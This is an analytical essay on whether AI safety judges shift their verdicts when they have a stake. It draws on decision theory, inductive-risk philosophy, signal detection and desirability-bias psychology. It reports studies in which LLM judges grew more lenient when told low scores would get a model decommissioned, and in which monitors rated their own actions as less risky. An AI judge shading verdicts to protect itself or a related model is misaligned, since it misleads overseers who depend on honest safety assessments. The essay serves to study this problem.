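# Wishful Thinking and Evaluator Stake in AI Safety Judgments

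## What does it mean to confuse a desirable outcome with a likely one?

Wishful thinking, a concept from the psychology of forecasting, is the tendency to expect an outcome more strongly because one wants it. It matters for AI safety because the evaluators who decide whether an AI system is safe often have an interest in the answer. Companies assess their own products and pay people to rate outputs. They also increasingly use other AI models as graders, some of them closely related to the model being tested. An evaluator's interest might change what they believe about the system, or only what they are willing to approve. These two effects look the same from outside, and much of the published work cannot distinguish them.

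Take a small case. A prompt asks for a description of common household chemical hazards for a safety guide. The answer lists cleaning products that react with one another and names the vapour that bleach gives off with ammonia. All of it is accurate. It contains no warnings and no advice on ventilation or storage, and it presents the reactions as general knowledge. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, designed answers like this one to be hard to call, and had language models grade them as safe or unsafe. In one version of the test, the instructions added that models with consistently low safety scores would be "decommissioned and permanently removed from production deployment". That sentence changes nothing about the answer. A judge that writes "unsafe" without it and "safe" with it has let the fate of a model into a question about bleach. (Gupta and colleagues report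 totals, in which the judges grew somewhat more lenient, and no result for this single answer.)

### LLM judges and what they return

An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade the output or behaviour of a model, often a different one. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive. Anthropic has run its test kit, Petri, on each of its new Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model simulates situations for the model under test, and a separate judge model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic says the scores run from 0 to 1 and cover behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user appears to want or believe. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, partly so that people would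 see its results as neutral.

Judges give their answers in different forms. Gupta and colleagues asked for the word SAFE or UNSAFE, a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason. In *SurvAIval* (2026), a test of self-preservation in AI agents, the judge rates severity from 0 to 3, and the researchers count any score of 1 or higher as self-preservation. They also use a second judge for one model's episodes, so that no model grades itself. Researchers can also skip the written answer and use the probability that the judge model assigns to the word "yes", a technique that *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) builds on. So a safety judgment is a verdict, score or probability about whether an output, an action or a whole system is harmful.

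A judge that gives a 40 percent chance of harm leaves the reader to decide what to do about it, whereas a verdict of SAFE already includes that decision. A judge could give that verdict whether it put the chance of harm at 5 percent or at 45 percent.

"Harmful" also depends on whose rules apply. A poison-control service and a homework app for children could reasonably disagree about whether the bleach answer is harmful. According to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), LLM judges adapt poorly to such differences, so practitioners who mean to apply their own policy end up applying that of a big AI company. Anyone who calls a verdict biased needs to say first which rule the judge should have followed.

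### Four places where a wish can enter

Suppose the judge in the bleach case would prefer the other model to survive. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that it would put the chance of harm from the answer at 40 percent if it had nothing at stake, and that it calls anything above 30 percent unsafe.

The preference could steer which evidence the judge looks for. The judge might note that any cleaning-product label carries similar facts, but fail to check whether the answer includes warnings. People did something similar in the experiment reported in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, where participants chose which "psychics" to consult about their own lotteries. Those with a stronger preference for good news chose psychics who predicted more wins, and participants who saw more predicted wins later believed they had won more often.

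Alternatively, the judge may consider all the evidence, including the missing warnings, but give it less weight, which lowers the estimated probability of harm from 40 percent to 25.

A third possibility is that the judge's estimate stays at 40 percent while its decision threshold, the probability of harm above which it says "unsafe", rises to 50 percent. The judge's opinion of the answer hasn't changed, but it now needs more certainty to call the answer unsafe. Judges' verdicts are very sensitive to this threshold. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) loosened the threshold wording in the judges' instructions and found that between 32 and 70.5 percent of verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Nearly all of the flips went from unsafe to safe, though nobody had given the judges a reason to prefer either verdict. Moving the threshold is not always a mistake, since the harm from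 false alarms can justify it.

Finally, the judge can keep its estimate at 40 percent and the bar at 30 but still write SAFE, so that its report contradicts its conclusion. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues distinguish a person's internal belief from the judgment the person communicates, and the same distinction is needed here. A report can also mislead without a motive. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models tend to attach higher probabilities to hedging words than people do, so an operator who reads that a fault is "improbable" may be more reassured than the model's estimate warrants.

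All four routes can produce the same verdict. Only a slanted search and a lowered estimate involve a changed belief about harm; a judge who raises the bar or reports falsely may see the danger as clearly as before. Gupta and colleagues could not examine the probabilities underlying the verdicts because the interface they used to reach the judges did not expose them.

The scheme adapts one from *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a 2007 paper in which the psychologists Krizan and Windschitl divided forecasting into searching for evidence, evaluating it and forming a response. Their last stage covers both the threshold and the report. Sometimes it is hard to tell which of the two is affecting a forecast. For example, Park and colleagues cite oil-industry experts who predicted that a well would succeed while putting its chances below 30 percent.

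Researchers can partly separate the ways desire affects people's predictions. In *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026) made some colours more desirable than others, then had 147 participants predict the colour of a square drawn at random from a two-colour grid. They fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence accumulating until it reaches a boundary. Participants needed less evidence to predict the colour they wanted, and they more readily took the evidence as favouring that colour. Desire can therefore shift both the threshold and the reading of the evidence in the same task, and finding one shift does not rule out the other.

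### Desirability bias and its lookalikes

Wishful thinking is more precisely called desirability bias, and Krizan and Windschitl define it causally. It occurs when an outcome's desirability makes someone expect it more, or its undesirability makes them expect it less. To demonstrate it, a researcher has to change what the person wants while holding the evidence fixed, then see whether the expectation changes. Much of what people ordinarily offer as proof doesn't meet this standard.

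Overoptimism counts as confusing a desirable outcome with a likely one only when a wish causes it. It can also come from a mistaken theory, as when a roulette player misunderstands runs of luck, or from missing information, as when nobody has told a patient what makes people vulnerable to a disease. Likewise, a judge model that underrates the bleach answer because it learned too little about poisonings would do so with or without the sentence about shutdown. The machine-learning literature does not always make this distinction. *BiasScope* (2026) lists "optimism bias" among judge biases but defines it as overestimating good outcomes and underestimating risks, without mentioning anything the judge might want.

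A correlation between hopes and expectations is also weak evidence of wishful thinking. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73 percent of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Wishful thinking could explain this pattern, but what voters knew about a candidate could also have shaped both their preference and their forecast, and some may have come to support the man they expected to win. Similarly, an engineer who has watched a model pass months of careful tests may both hope and believe that it is safe, and the tests would explain both.

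Desirability bias is a form of motivated reasoning, which Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe as a greater likelihood of reaching the conclusions one wants to reach. They contrast such directional goals with the goal of being accurate. One example is deciding that a test was invalid after doing badly on it. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) think the evidence for motivated reasoning in general is compelling, but they treat forecasts separately because a forecast is usually checked against what happens. Someone who expects to be proved wrong or badly disappointed has a reason to restrain their optimism. Krizan and Windschitl point out that wanting something can even make people less hopeful about it.

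Some safety judgments are forecasts, such as whether a model will help someone poison a neighbour within a year of release, and events may expose a bad one. Others are closer to classifications, such as whether an answer is harmful, and in ordinary testing nobody checks them later. If the prospect of being checked is what restrains wishful forecasts, we would expect wishes to influence verdicts on stored answers more than predictions about released systems. This is a conjecture, since Krizan and Windschitl were writing about people.

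The last thing that can be mistaken for desirability bias is justified confidence. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and so has some reason to expect a better result. For this reason, Krizan and Windschitl restrict desirability bias to outcomes that the person does not control. A developer who wants a system to be safe and has the means to repair it likewise has some reason to expect that it will be safe. In the bleach case, if low scores lead to shutdown, a judge disposed to give high scores can reasonably expect the other model to survive. But a high score does not make the answer less dangerous, so the judge's control over the score would not justify confidence that the answer is safe.

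### What could a model have at stake?

An evaluator has a stake in a verdict when its consequences are good or bad for the evaluator or for something the evaluator favours. A person's stake is usually easy to identify. For example, a rater may lose work if a product fails its tests. For a language model, "stake" could mean several things, and a model may have one kind of stake without the others.

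An evaluator may be judging its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models acting as safety monitors rate an action as less risky or more correct when the conversation implicitly presents it as their own. Explicitly telling a model that the action came from the same model did not by itself have this effect, which makes the bias harder to explain as something like pride.

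A judge model may also be related to the model it evaluates. *Preference Leakage* (2025) distinguishes cases in which the judge and the model that generated another model's training data are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favored candidates from their own family even though no judge graded its own text. Most of that preference, 61 percent in one analysis, disappeared once the researchers accounted for how probable the text was under the judge model. Much of the preference therefore seems to come from familiarity, which is different from wanting a related model to win.

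A judge can also have a stake when someone tells it what will follow from its verdict, as in the bleach case. The shutdown threatened there would affect the evaluated model, not the judge, so the judge has a stake only if it in some sense favours that model.

The judge may also want nothing at all. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models learn from their training text to simulate many kinds of character, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Human writing presumably includes many people who mark more gently when a bad mark would put someone out of work. A model could reproduce that pattern when it reads the word "decommissioned", much as it reproduces the tone of a condolence letter.

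Whether this would still count as wanting depends partly on one's theory of desire. On the dispositionalist view in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a system has desires if its behaviour as a whole is that of a being acting on its beliefs to satisfy those desires. By that standard, a steady tendency to protect other models, by whatever means each situation offered, would be strong evidence of a desire to protect them, but one softened verdict is very weak evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) urges caution about reading beliefs and goals into such results, and compares a model to an actor who can play an autocrat or a gangster on request. Asking the model doesn't help much either, because it is contested whether models are inclined to report their internal states accurately, as *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) acknowledges. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether later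 training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

The experiments on LLM judges measure behaviour, so they can show how much a verdict changed when a sentence about consequences was added, but not which of these kinds of stake, if any, the judge had. For a developer who relies on the verdict, the error is the same size whatever the judge's stake.

### How much research there is

Little research addresses the question directly, and what exists is scattered across several fields. In psychology, Krizan and Windschitl searched published and unpublished work for experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was and then asked participants to forecast it. They found 30, most of them about games of chance. Research on conflicts of interest among professionals has developed largely separately from this work.

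Researchers have tested LLM judges for what *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) calls a long catalogue of biases. An answer's position, length, fake references and rich formatting all sway judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges that reason before answering resist the biases it tested better than judges that don't. Almost all the biases in the catalogue concern how an answer looks or the text around it. In April 2026, Gupta and colleagues wrote that no earlier work had examined whether judges adapt their verdicts to signals about what will happen to the evaluated model. Studies of authorship and model-family preference come closer, but they vary who wrote the text without varying the consequences of the verdict.

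## When should the stakes change a safety verdict?

A judge may be acting reasonably when it raises its decision threshold because a false alarm could shut a model down. Decision theory gives a formula for how far the threshold should move. Under the same theory, some consequences should make a judge stricter, which helps distinguish sensible leniency from bias.

### The break-even probability

A judge can raise a false alarm by calling a harmless answer unsafe, at a cost F, or miss a harm by calling a harmful answer safe, at a cost M. Suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing and that the judge puts the probability of harm at p. "Unsafe" is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. The expected cost of "safe" is pM. "Unsafe" is therefore the better verdict when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

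p > F/(F + M).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for any choice between acting and holding back.

If a false alarm has a loss of F = 1 and a missed harm has a loss of M = 9, the threshold for calling an answer "unsafe" is 0.10. An answer with a 20 percent chance of being harmful is over that threshold, since "unsafe" has an expected loss of 0.8 and "safe" has one of 1.8. If false alarms can get a good model shut down, and this raises F to 4, the threshold rises to 4/13, or about 0.31. The expected loss of "unsafe" is now 3.2 while that of "safe" is still 1.8, so the verdict flips to "safe", although the judge still puts the chance of harm at 20 percent. If the developer is instead about to release the model to millions of people, and this raises M to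 99 while F stays at 1, the threshold falls to 0.01. The judge should then flag any answer that it thinks has more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful.

A threat of shutdown may rationally make a judge more lenient, but the prospect of mass deployment should make it stricter. If a judge becomes more lenient in both cases, the consequences of error don't explain its behaviour well.

A wide release should change the threshold only if it changes the ratio of F to M. It raises M, but it also raises F, because a false alarm then deprives more people of a useful answer. If both grow a hundredfold, the threshold stays the same. The judge should become stricter if the damage grows faster than the usefulness, for instance because a popular model attracts more people looking for poisons. It is harder to think of a reason for wide release to make the judge more lenient.

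In the shutdown example, the threat added 3 to the loss from a false alarm and nothing to the loss from a correct "unsafe" verdict. But if the judge has a stake in the model's survival whether or not the model is safe, every "unsafe" verdict carries an added loss S, and the threshold becomes (F + S)/(F + M). With F = 1, M = 9 and S = 3, the threshold is 0.40, compared with 0.31 when only wrongful shutdowns count. Once S is as large as M, no probability of harm is high enough to make "unsafe" the better verdict. A developer is unlikely to count the shutdown of a dangerous model as a loss of this kind, so a judge that does is serving the model's interests rather than the developer's.

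A single verdict also rarely decides a model's fate. In the instructions that Gupta and colleagues used, the threat applied to models with *consistently* low scores. If there is one chance in a thousand that this particular verdict decides whether the model is shut down, only a thousandth of the loss from a wrongful shutdown belongs in F. To raise F from 1 to 4, that loss would have to be 3,000, more than 300 times the loss from a missed harm. A judge whose verdicts on single answers shift a lot with the stakes either values the survival of models very highly or isn't weighing losses in this way.

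### Whose costs count?

The formula doesn't specify whose costs F and M should represent. Gupta and colleagues asked their judges to grade answers, not to decide which models should stay in service, so one could argue that the judges should not have considered the shutdown. The people who decide on shutdowns can weigh the loss of a model themselves, using the verdicts as evidence. If the judges have already allowed for that loss, those people will unknowingly count it twice.

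Someone who wants a grader to consider decommissioning can easily say so in the instructions. A warning that low scores could lead to decommissioning is not an instruction to consider it when scoring. The objection that mentioning it seems to be a request to consider it has some force, since a human grader might well wonder why else they had been told.

A judge asked "only to classify" must still weigh how bad each kind of error would be. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows this with medical triage. An earlier test had found that the consumer service ChatGPT Health sent only about 48 percent of true emergencies to an emergency department, while wrongly sending about 10 percent of other cases. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, and separately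 for a recommendation. The probabilities ranked patients very well. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model caught roughly one and a half times as many emergencies, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

Much of the failure therefore looks like a badly placed threshold, but not all of it, since the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers also could not query the original version of the product. When they didn't specify how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, different models behaved as if they weighed them quite differently. A judge without stated weights still applies a threshold that nobody chose. Yamin and colleagues argue that no single trade-off is correct for everyone, because a crowded city hospital and an anxious parent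 at midnight may reasonably want different ones.

The sensible standard for a judge that has to classify content is to apply the threshold its operator wants, and to keep to it whatever the verdict will do to the model. Some operators do choose a balance of errors in advance. The designers of *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, built its automated evaluators to minimise the "false-safe rate", meaning how often an evaluator passes a response that breaks the rules. That amounts to giving M a high value. (It can't be the whole of their policy, since an evaluator that flagged everything would have a false-safe rate of zero.)

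But the operator may have a stake too. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that under current safety frameworks the developer selects the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own precautions are sufficient, and so decides which of the risks it creates society should tolerate. A judge could apply such a threshold consistently and still reach verdicts that suit the developer.

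### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science had much the same dispute about scientists in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments, because their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

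*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) illustrates the point with a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Suppose sample tests show that each batch is equally likely to be good. One might still accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a bad batch of vaccine does much more damage. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and Rudner's reasoning is now known as the argument from inductive risk.

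Jeffrey drew the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that scientists should report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and let each user weigh the consequences of being wrong. The hypothesis that a vaccine contains no active virus, for example, doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, and evidence that is good enough for a monkey may not be good enough for a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all must therefore fail either the physician or the vet. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. By the same reasoning, a safety judge should report a probability, such as 20 percent, and let the operators of a poison-control service and a children's homework app set their own thresholds.

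Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability of 20 percent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 20 percent, so the scientist still has to decide that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for the view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. His answer seems better than he made it sound, because a person can believe something to a degree without having decided to accept anything. But reporting that degree of belief to someone else is an act with consequences.

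Another objection is that value judgments enter long before anyone calculates a probability. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a dioxin study that Dow Chemical toxicologists published in 1978 and regulators relied on for years. Pathologists evaluated the same rat liver slides for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and the tumour counts differed each time. The seven members of the 1990 team used a new classification scheme meant to make matters clearer, but they still disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote.

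A pathologist who calls every borderline slide benign will make dioxin look safer than it is, and one who calls every borderline slide malignant will make it look more dangerous. A regulator who sees only the counts cannot correct for either habit. Douglas argues that the pathologists therefore had to consider the consequences of error even when they seemed to be only describing the slides. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help, but the livers of rats on the higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning. Graders of borderline answers, such as the bleach description, face the same kind of choice.

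Douglas also takes up Rudner's regress in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Scientists who attach an error estimate to each uncertain step still have to judge whether that estimate is reliable enough, which moves the value judgment back a level and makes it harder to see.

Douglas allows values to determine how much evidence a claim needs, but not to take the place of evidence. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, quotes Douglas's 2009 book: "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so." Lewens gives the example of a scientist who must say whether a stretch of coast will collapse into the sea within five years. How bad it would be to move residents needlessly can affect how much evidence the scientist demands, but it has no bearing on how likely the collapse is. Similarly, a judge that raises its threshold from 0.10 to 0.31 because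 of the harm wrongful shutdowns cause is using values as Douglas permits. It is engaging in wishful thinking if it keeps the threshold at 0.10 but lowers its estimate from 0.20 to 0.08 because it dislikes shutdowns.

Lewens doubts that the ban on values as evidence can be absolute. A careful ethical argument differs from a wish, and some scientific hypotheses mix fact with evaluation. "This answer is harmful" looks like such a hypothesis. Whoever judges the bleach answer needs a view about what counts as harm and which risks adults may knowingly run. Those ethical views are directly relevant to the verdict, but what happens to the model that wrote the answer is still irrelevant.

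Not everyone accepts the argument from inductive risk. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with critics of Rudner's own version but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by reconsidering the form in which they must communicate results. The form matters for LLM judges too, because one that may answer only SAFE or UNSAFE cannot follow Jeffrey's proposal and report a probability instead. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that a recent defence of value-free risk assessment defeats some formulations of the argument, but maintain that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The threshold formula, for example, cannot be applied until someone supplies F and M.

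For LLM judges, Jeffrey's advice to report a probability instead of a verdict still seems the best available where the output format allows it. Douglas is right that value judgments may influence a reported 20 percent, but the same judgments influence a bare verdict, which also depends on a threshold.

### Measuring leniency from verdicts alone

Researchers often have only the verdicts. If they know which items are really harmful, they can use signal detection theory, which treats a judge as an observer who says "unsafe" whenever the evidence of harm passes some bar. The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the judge calls unsafe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it calls unsafe. Two measures follow:

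d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1, and 16 percent about −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines sensitivity, d', as the distance between the evidence for harmful items and the evidence for harmless ones, in units of their spread. A judge with a d' of 0 cannot tell the two groups apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the judge's threshold for saying "unsafe", relative to the midpoint between the groups. A judge with a positive c is reluctant to say "unsafe", and one with a negative c says it readily.

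A hypothetical judge has a d' of 2, sees equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and follows the threshold formula exactly. With F = 1 and M = 9, it calls 98 percent of the harmful answers and 54 percent of the harmless ones unsafe, and c is about −1.1. When the threat of shutdown raises F to 4, those rates fall to 92 and 28 percent and c rises to about −0.4, while d' stays at 2. The share of all answers that the judge calls unsafe drops from 76 to 60 percent, even though its beliefs haven't changed. If the threat had instead lowered the hit rate to 92 percent and left false alarms at 54 percent, d' would have fallen to about 1.3, meaning that the judge had become worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones.

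Language models shift their criterion easily. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies these measures to refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. It reports that system prompts shift the criterion more than they change sensitivity. By contrast, in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, both increased sensitivity and shifted the criterion. That study covered 168,000 trials with three models.

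A shift in c does not prove that only the threshold moved, because c measures only the gap between the threshold and the evidence, and either could have moved. Suppose a judge keeps its threshold fixed but, out of wishfulness, sees every item as somewhat less harmful. It will produce the same hits and false alarms as a judge that sees the items accurately and has raised its threshold by the same amount. These measures separate skill from leniency, but they do not show whether the leniency comes from a changed view of the harm or a changed threshold.

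### Can a reported probability be shaded?

If we next ask the judge for its probability, the answer may already reflect the stakes. Weber (1994) argues in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* that when people have to put a single figure on something uncertain, they consider whether it would be worse to guess too high or too low, and lean away from the worse error. In one experiment, participants said what probability they took "slight chance" to mean for stomach trouble and for skin cancer. Those who thought themselves equally prone to both gave a higher figure for skin cancer. Underestimating a cancer risk can be fatal, whereas overestimating it may lead only to some unnecessary check-ups.

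The same thing happens when people estimate the "true" value of a used car. They give more weight to low valuations if they are acting for the buyer, and to high ones if they are acting for the seller. Weber illustrates this with a Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. With plausible weights, a buyer would put its true price at $2,025 and a seller with the same information would put it at $2,275.

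Stakes can change the probability of harm that a safety judge reports without changing what it believes. Suppose a judge must report one figure for the rate of harm from a certain type of answer, and thinks every value between 10 and 30 percent is equally likely. Suppose also that the loss from an error grows in proportion to its size. If guessing too high and guessing too low are equally bad, the best report is 20 percent. If guessing too low is nine times as bad, the best report is 28 percent, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the true rate is higher. That one in ten is F/(F + M) again, with F now the loss per point of overestimating and M the loss per point of underestimating. If a threat of shutdown raises F from 1 to 4, the best report drops to about 24 percent, even though the judge's beliefs are the same. If the operator compares a figure already raised for safety with a threshold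 that is already low, the same caution is counted twice.

Weber expects such shading only where the quantity is uncertain and erring in one direction is worse than erring in the other. Even then it may not be common. Weber's review cites Bar-Hillel and Budescu, who found that people estimated the probabilities of uncertain events without bias when asked directly. The consequences of error may affect people's choices and their reading of vague phrases more than their direct estimates.

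Small language models seem less steady. Yamin and colleagues asked six of them, the largest with 12 billion parameters, for the probabilities of events such as a student dropping out, then presented the same facts in a new conversation along with the consequences of acting wrongly and of failing to act. The stated probabilities moved 10 to 27 percentage points more than random variation would explain, depending on the model and prompt style. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. The measure ignores the direction of each shift, so it does not show that the models moved towards what anyone wanted.

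Both of these teams asked for a probability before mentioning the stakes, which gives a clean baseline. But wishful thinking, if it occurs, happens after the judge learns the stakes, and a probability it gives then may reflect a change in its belief or only in what it reports.

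## Do people judge an outcome more likely because they want it?

Many experiments show that people predict an outcome more often when they want it. It is much less certain that they also believe it is more likely. When psychologists ask for a probability instead of a prediction, the effect of desire usually shrinks and sometimes disappears. When an outcome is very bad, people may even overstate its chances. In many of these experiments the participants know the exact odds, which helps separate a change in belief from a change in how likely an outcome must seem before they predict it.

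### The marked-card experiments

In 1951 the psychologist R. Marks published a study of children's expectations that became the model for most later work. As Krizan and Windschitl describe it, each child played with five pairs of card packs. The two packs in a pair held the same proportion of picture cards, from 10 percent in one pair to 90 percent in another, and the child knew the proportion. Drawing a picture card from one pack won a point, and drawing one from the other lost a point. Before each draw, Marks asked whether the child expected a picture, meaning "what you really believe will happen". Because both packs in a pair had the same odds, any consistent difference between the answers had to come from the points.

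When 10 percent of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Irwin repeated the game with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, the students expected to draw a marked card 61 percent of the time when it won points and 48 percent of the time when it lost them.

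Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that players had no reason to separate what they expected from what they wished. A child who says "picture" may only be expressing a wish for one. Later experimenters therefore urged participants to be accurate, or paid them for accuracy. Crandall and colleagues urged accuracy in 1955 and found an effect only in packs where half of the cards were marked. Budescu and Bruderman offered small payments in 1995 and found effects in other packs too, though the largest were again in the evenly split ones. They also had the experimenter choose the card for some participants, in case people who draw their own card feel they can influence it. Who chose the card made no difference in two of the three experiments.

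### Predictions and probabilities

Krizan and Windschitl's 2007 meta-analysis combined the experiments on games of chance. In 12 samples with 841 people, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when it was desirable as when it was undesirable (95 percent confidence interval 1.89 to 2.71). If people predict a card half the time when they don't want it, this means they would predict it about 69 percent of the time when they do. The average excludes Marks's results with children because they were so far from all the others. Encouraging accuracy seemed to make little difference. The odds ratio was 2.09 in studies that encouraged it and 2.31 in studies that didn't, though there were too few studies to rule out a real difference.

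When experimenters asked for a probability or a confidence rating instead, they found almost no effect on average. Across 9 samples with 286 people, the average difference between desirable and undesirable outcomes was g = 0.01, where g measures the gap in standard deviations and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Results varied between studies more than chance would explain, and about half leaned towards pessimism. In one exception, Biner and colleagues (1998) let people try to win a hamburger by picking the right card out of ten, and hungry participants were more confident of picking it than those who had eaten.

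The experimenters in these games had usually told people the odds, which makes the null result weaker evidence. Someone who knows that five cards in ten are marked can answer "50 percent", and may suspect that the experiment is testing their arithmetic, so a wish has little opportunity to affect the answer. But knowing that the chance is 50 percent doesn't tell people which card to predict. They need some other basis for choosing, and an obvious one is which card would win them the prize.

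Price and Marquez (2005) suggested that desire changes the decision threshold, which is how likely an outcome must seem before people predict it. On their account, people see the odds correctly but care more about correctly predicting a good outcome than about avoiding false hope, so they need less evidence to predict a card that wins money than one that loses it. At a 40 percent chance, they might predict the winning card but not the losing one. The same process occurs in a safety judge that keeps its estimate of harm but requires a higher estimate before saying "unsafe".

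Outside games of chance, people have to estimate probabilities that they can't take from the instructions. Krizan and Windschitl found a small average effect on likelihood judgments in such settings (g = 0.20, from 5 samples with 409 people), but individual results varied widely. Price (2000) assigned people to arbitrary teams for a darts contest and asked them to estimate each contestant's chances. People's estimates for their own team's contestant were 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team's estimates for the same contestant. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) promised some participants a lottery ticket if the Dow Jones index moved by a certain amount and others a ticket if it didn't, but this had no effect on the probabilities they gave. The study also offered $20 for the most accurate answer, which may have suppressed the bias.

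In another of these studies, Klein (1999) promised participants $15 if a particular contestant won a contest at estimating numbers of dots. Participants who knew nothing about how the contest was going showed no bias, but those who first learned that the contestant they were judging had won the opening trial were biased. They apparently gave this news more weight when they wanted that contestant to win. People may therefore need some evidence to interpret before wanting an outcome changes how likely they think it is.

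### The biased-guessing account

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, proposed a different explanation for the card experiments. They argued that people generally judge the odds realistically, but tend to guess hopefully when a prediction feels arbitrary. On the threshold account, desire should bias any prediction for which the evidence is near the threshold. If people only guess hopefully, the bias should mostly disappear once they see even a slight reason to favour one answer.

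They first checked whether the card effect was real. In the older studies, the experimenter knew which cards were valuable and asked for predictions aloud, so a tone of voice could have given participants a hint. In the new version, a computer showed the values and recorded the answers out of the experimenter's sight. Fifteen students predicted draws from 30 decks of ten cards. In each deck, drawing a marked card would win a dollar, lose a dollar or do nothing, whatever the student had predicted. The students predicted a marked card 68.7 percent of the time when it won money, 50.0 percent when it was neutral and 38.0 percent when it lost money.

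Participants earned 25 cents for each correct prediction, which gave them little reason to resist the bias. When five of the ten cards were marked, either prediction was equally likely to be right, so predicting the outcome they wanted cost them nothing. When four were marked, predicting a marked card cost them five cents on average. The bias was largest in the evenly split decks.

The next experiment compared cards with trivia. Students chose between two answers to questions such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and one of the answers would win or lose them a dollar if it was true. The gap between the winning and losing conditions was 26 points in the card game. For trivia it was under 6 points and not statistically significant, even though Windschitl and colleagues had enlarged the trivia group to 39 people to avoid missing an effect. If wishes distorted how people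 read evidence, we would expect more bias in the trivia answers, since a vague idea about whales is easier to distort than a count of cards.

They then added questions that students had almost no hope of answering, such as which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp. The bias came back on these questions. Students chose an answer 48.3 percent of the time when it would win them money and 30.8 percent when it would lose them money. This fits the guessing account, but not neatly, because the ordinary questions also showed a bias, of about 9 points, and the difference between the two sets of questions was not significant.

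Two more card experiments changed how students answered. In one, 46 students either chose a card or moved a slider between "definitely" one mark and "definitely" the other. The gap between winning and losing cards was about 35 points among those who chose a card and about 8 points among those who used the slider, whose answers were counted only by which side of the middle they fell on. In the other experiment, 44 students used two sliders for every draw, one for their "statistical assessment" and one for their hunch. The prizes had no detectable effect on the assessments but shifted the hunches towards the card that paid.

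Later work has supported one part of this account and undermined another. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues had students predict the winners of races between toy cars from a blue team and a yellow team. In the first study, with 53 participants, yellow's supporters predicted a yellow win in 75 percent of races where the cars looked equally fast, compared with 43 percent for blue's supporters. The figures were 10 and 2 percent where yellow looked slower, and 85 and 83 percent where it looked faster.

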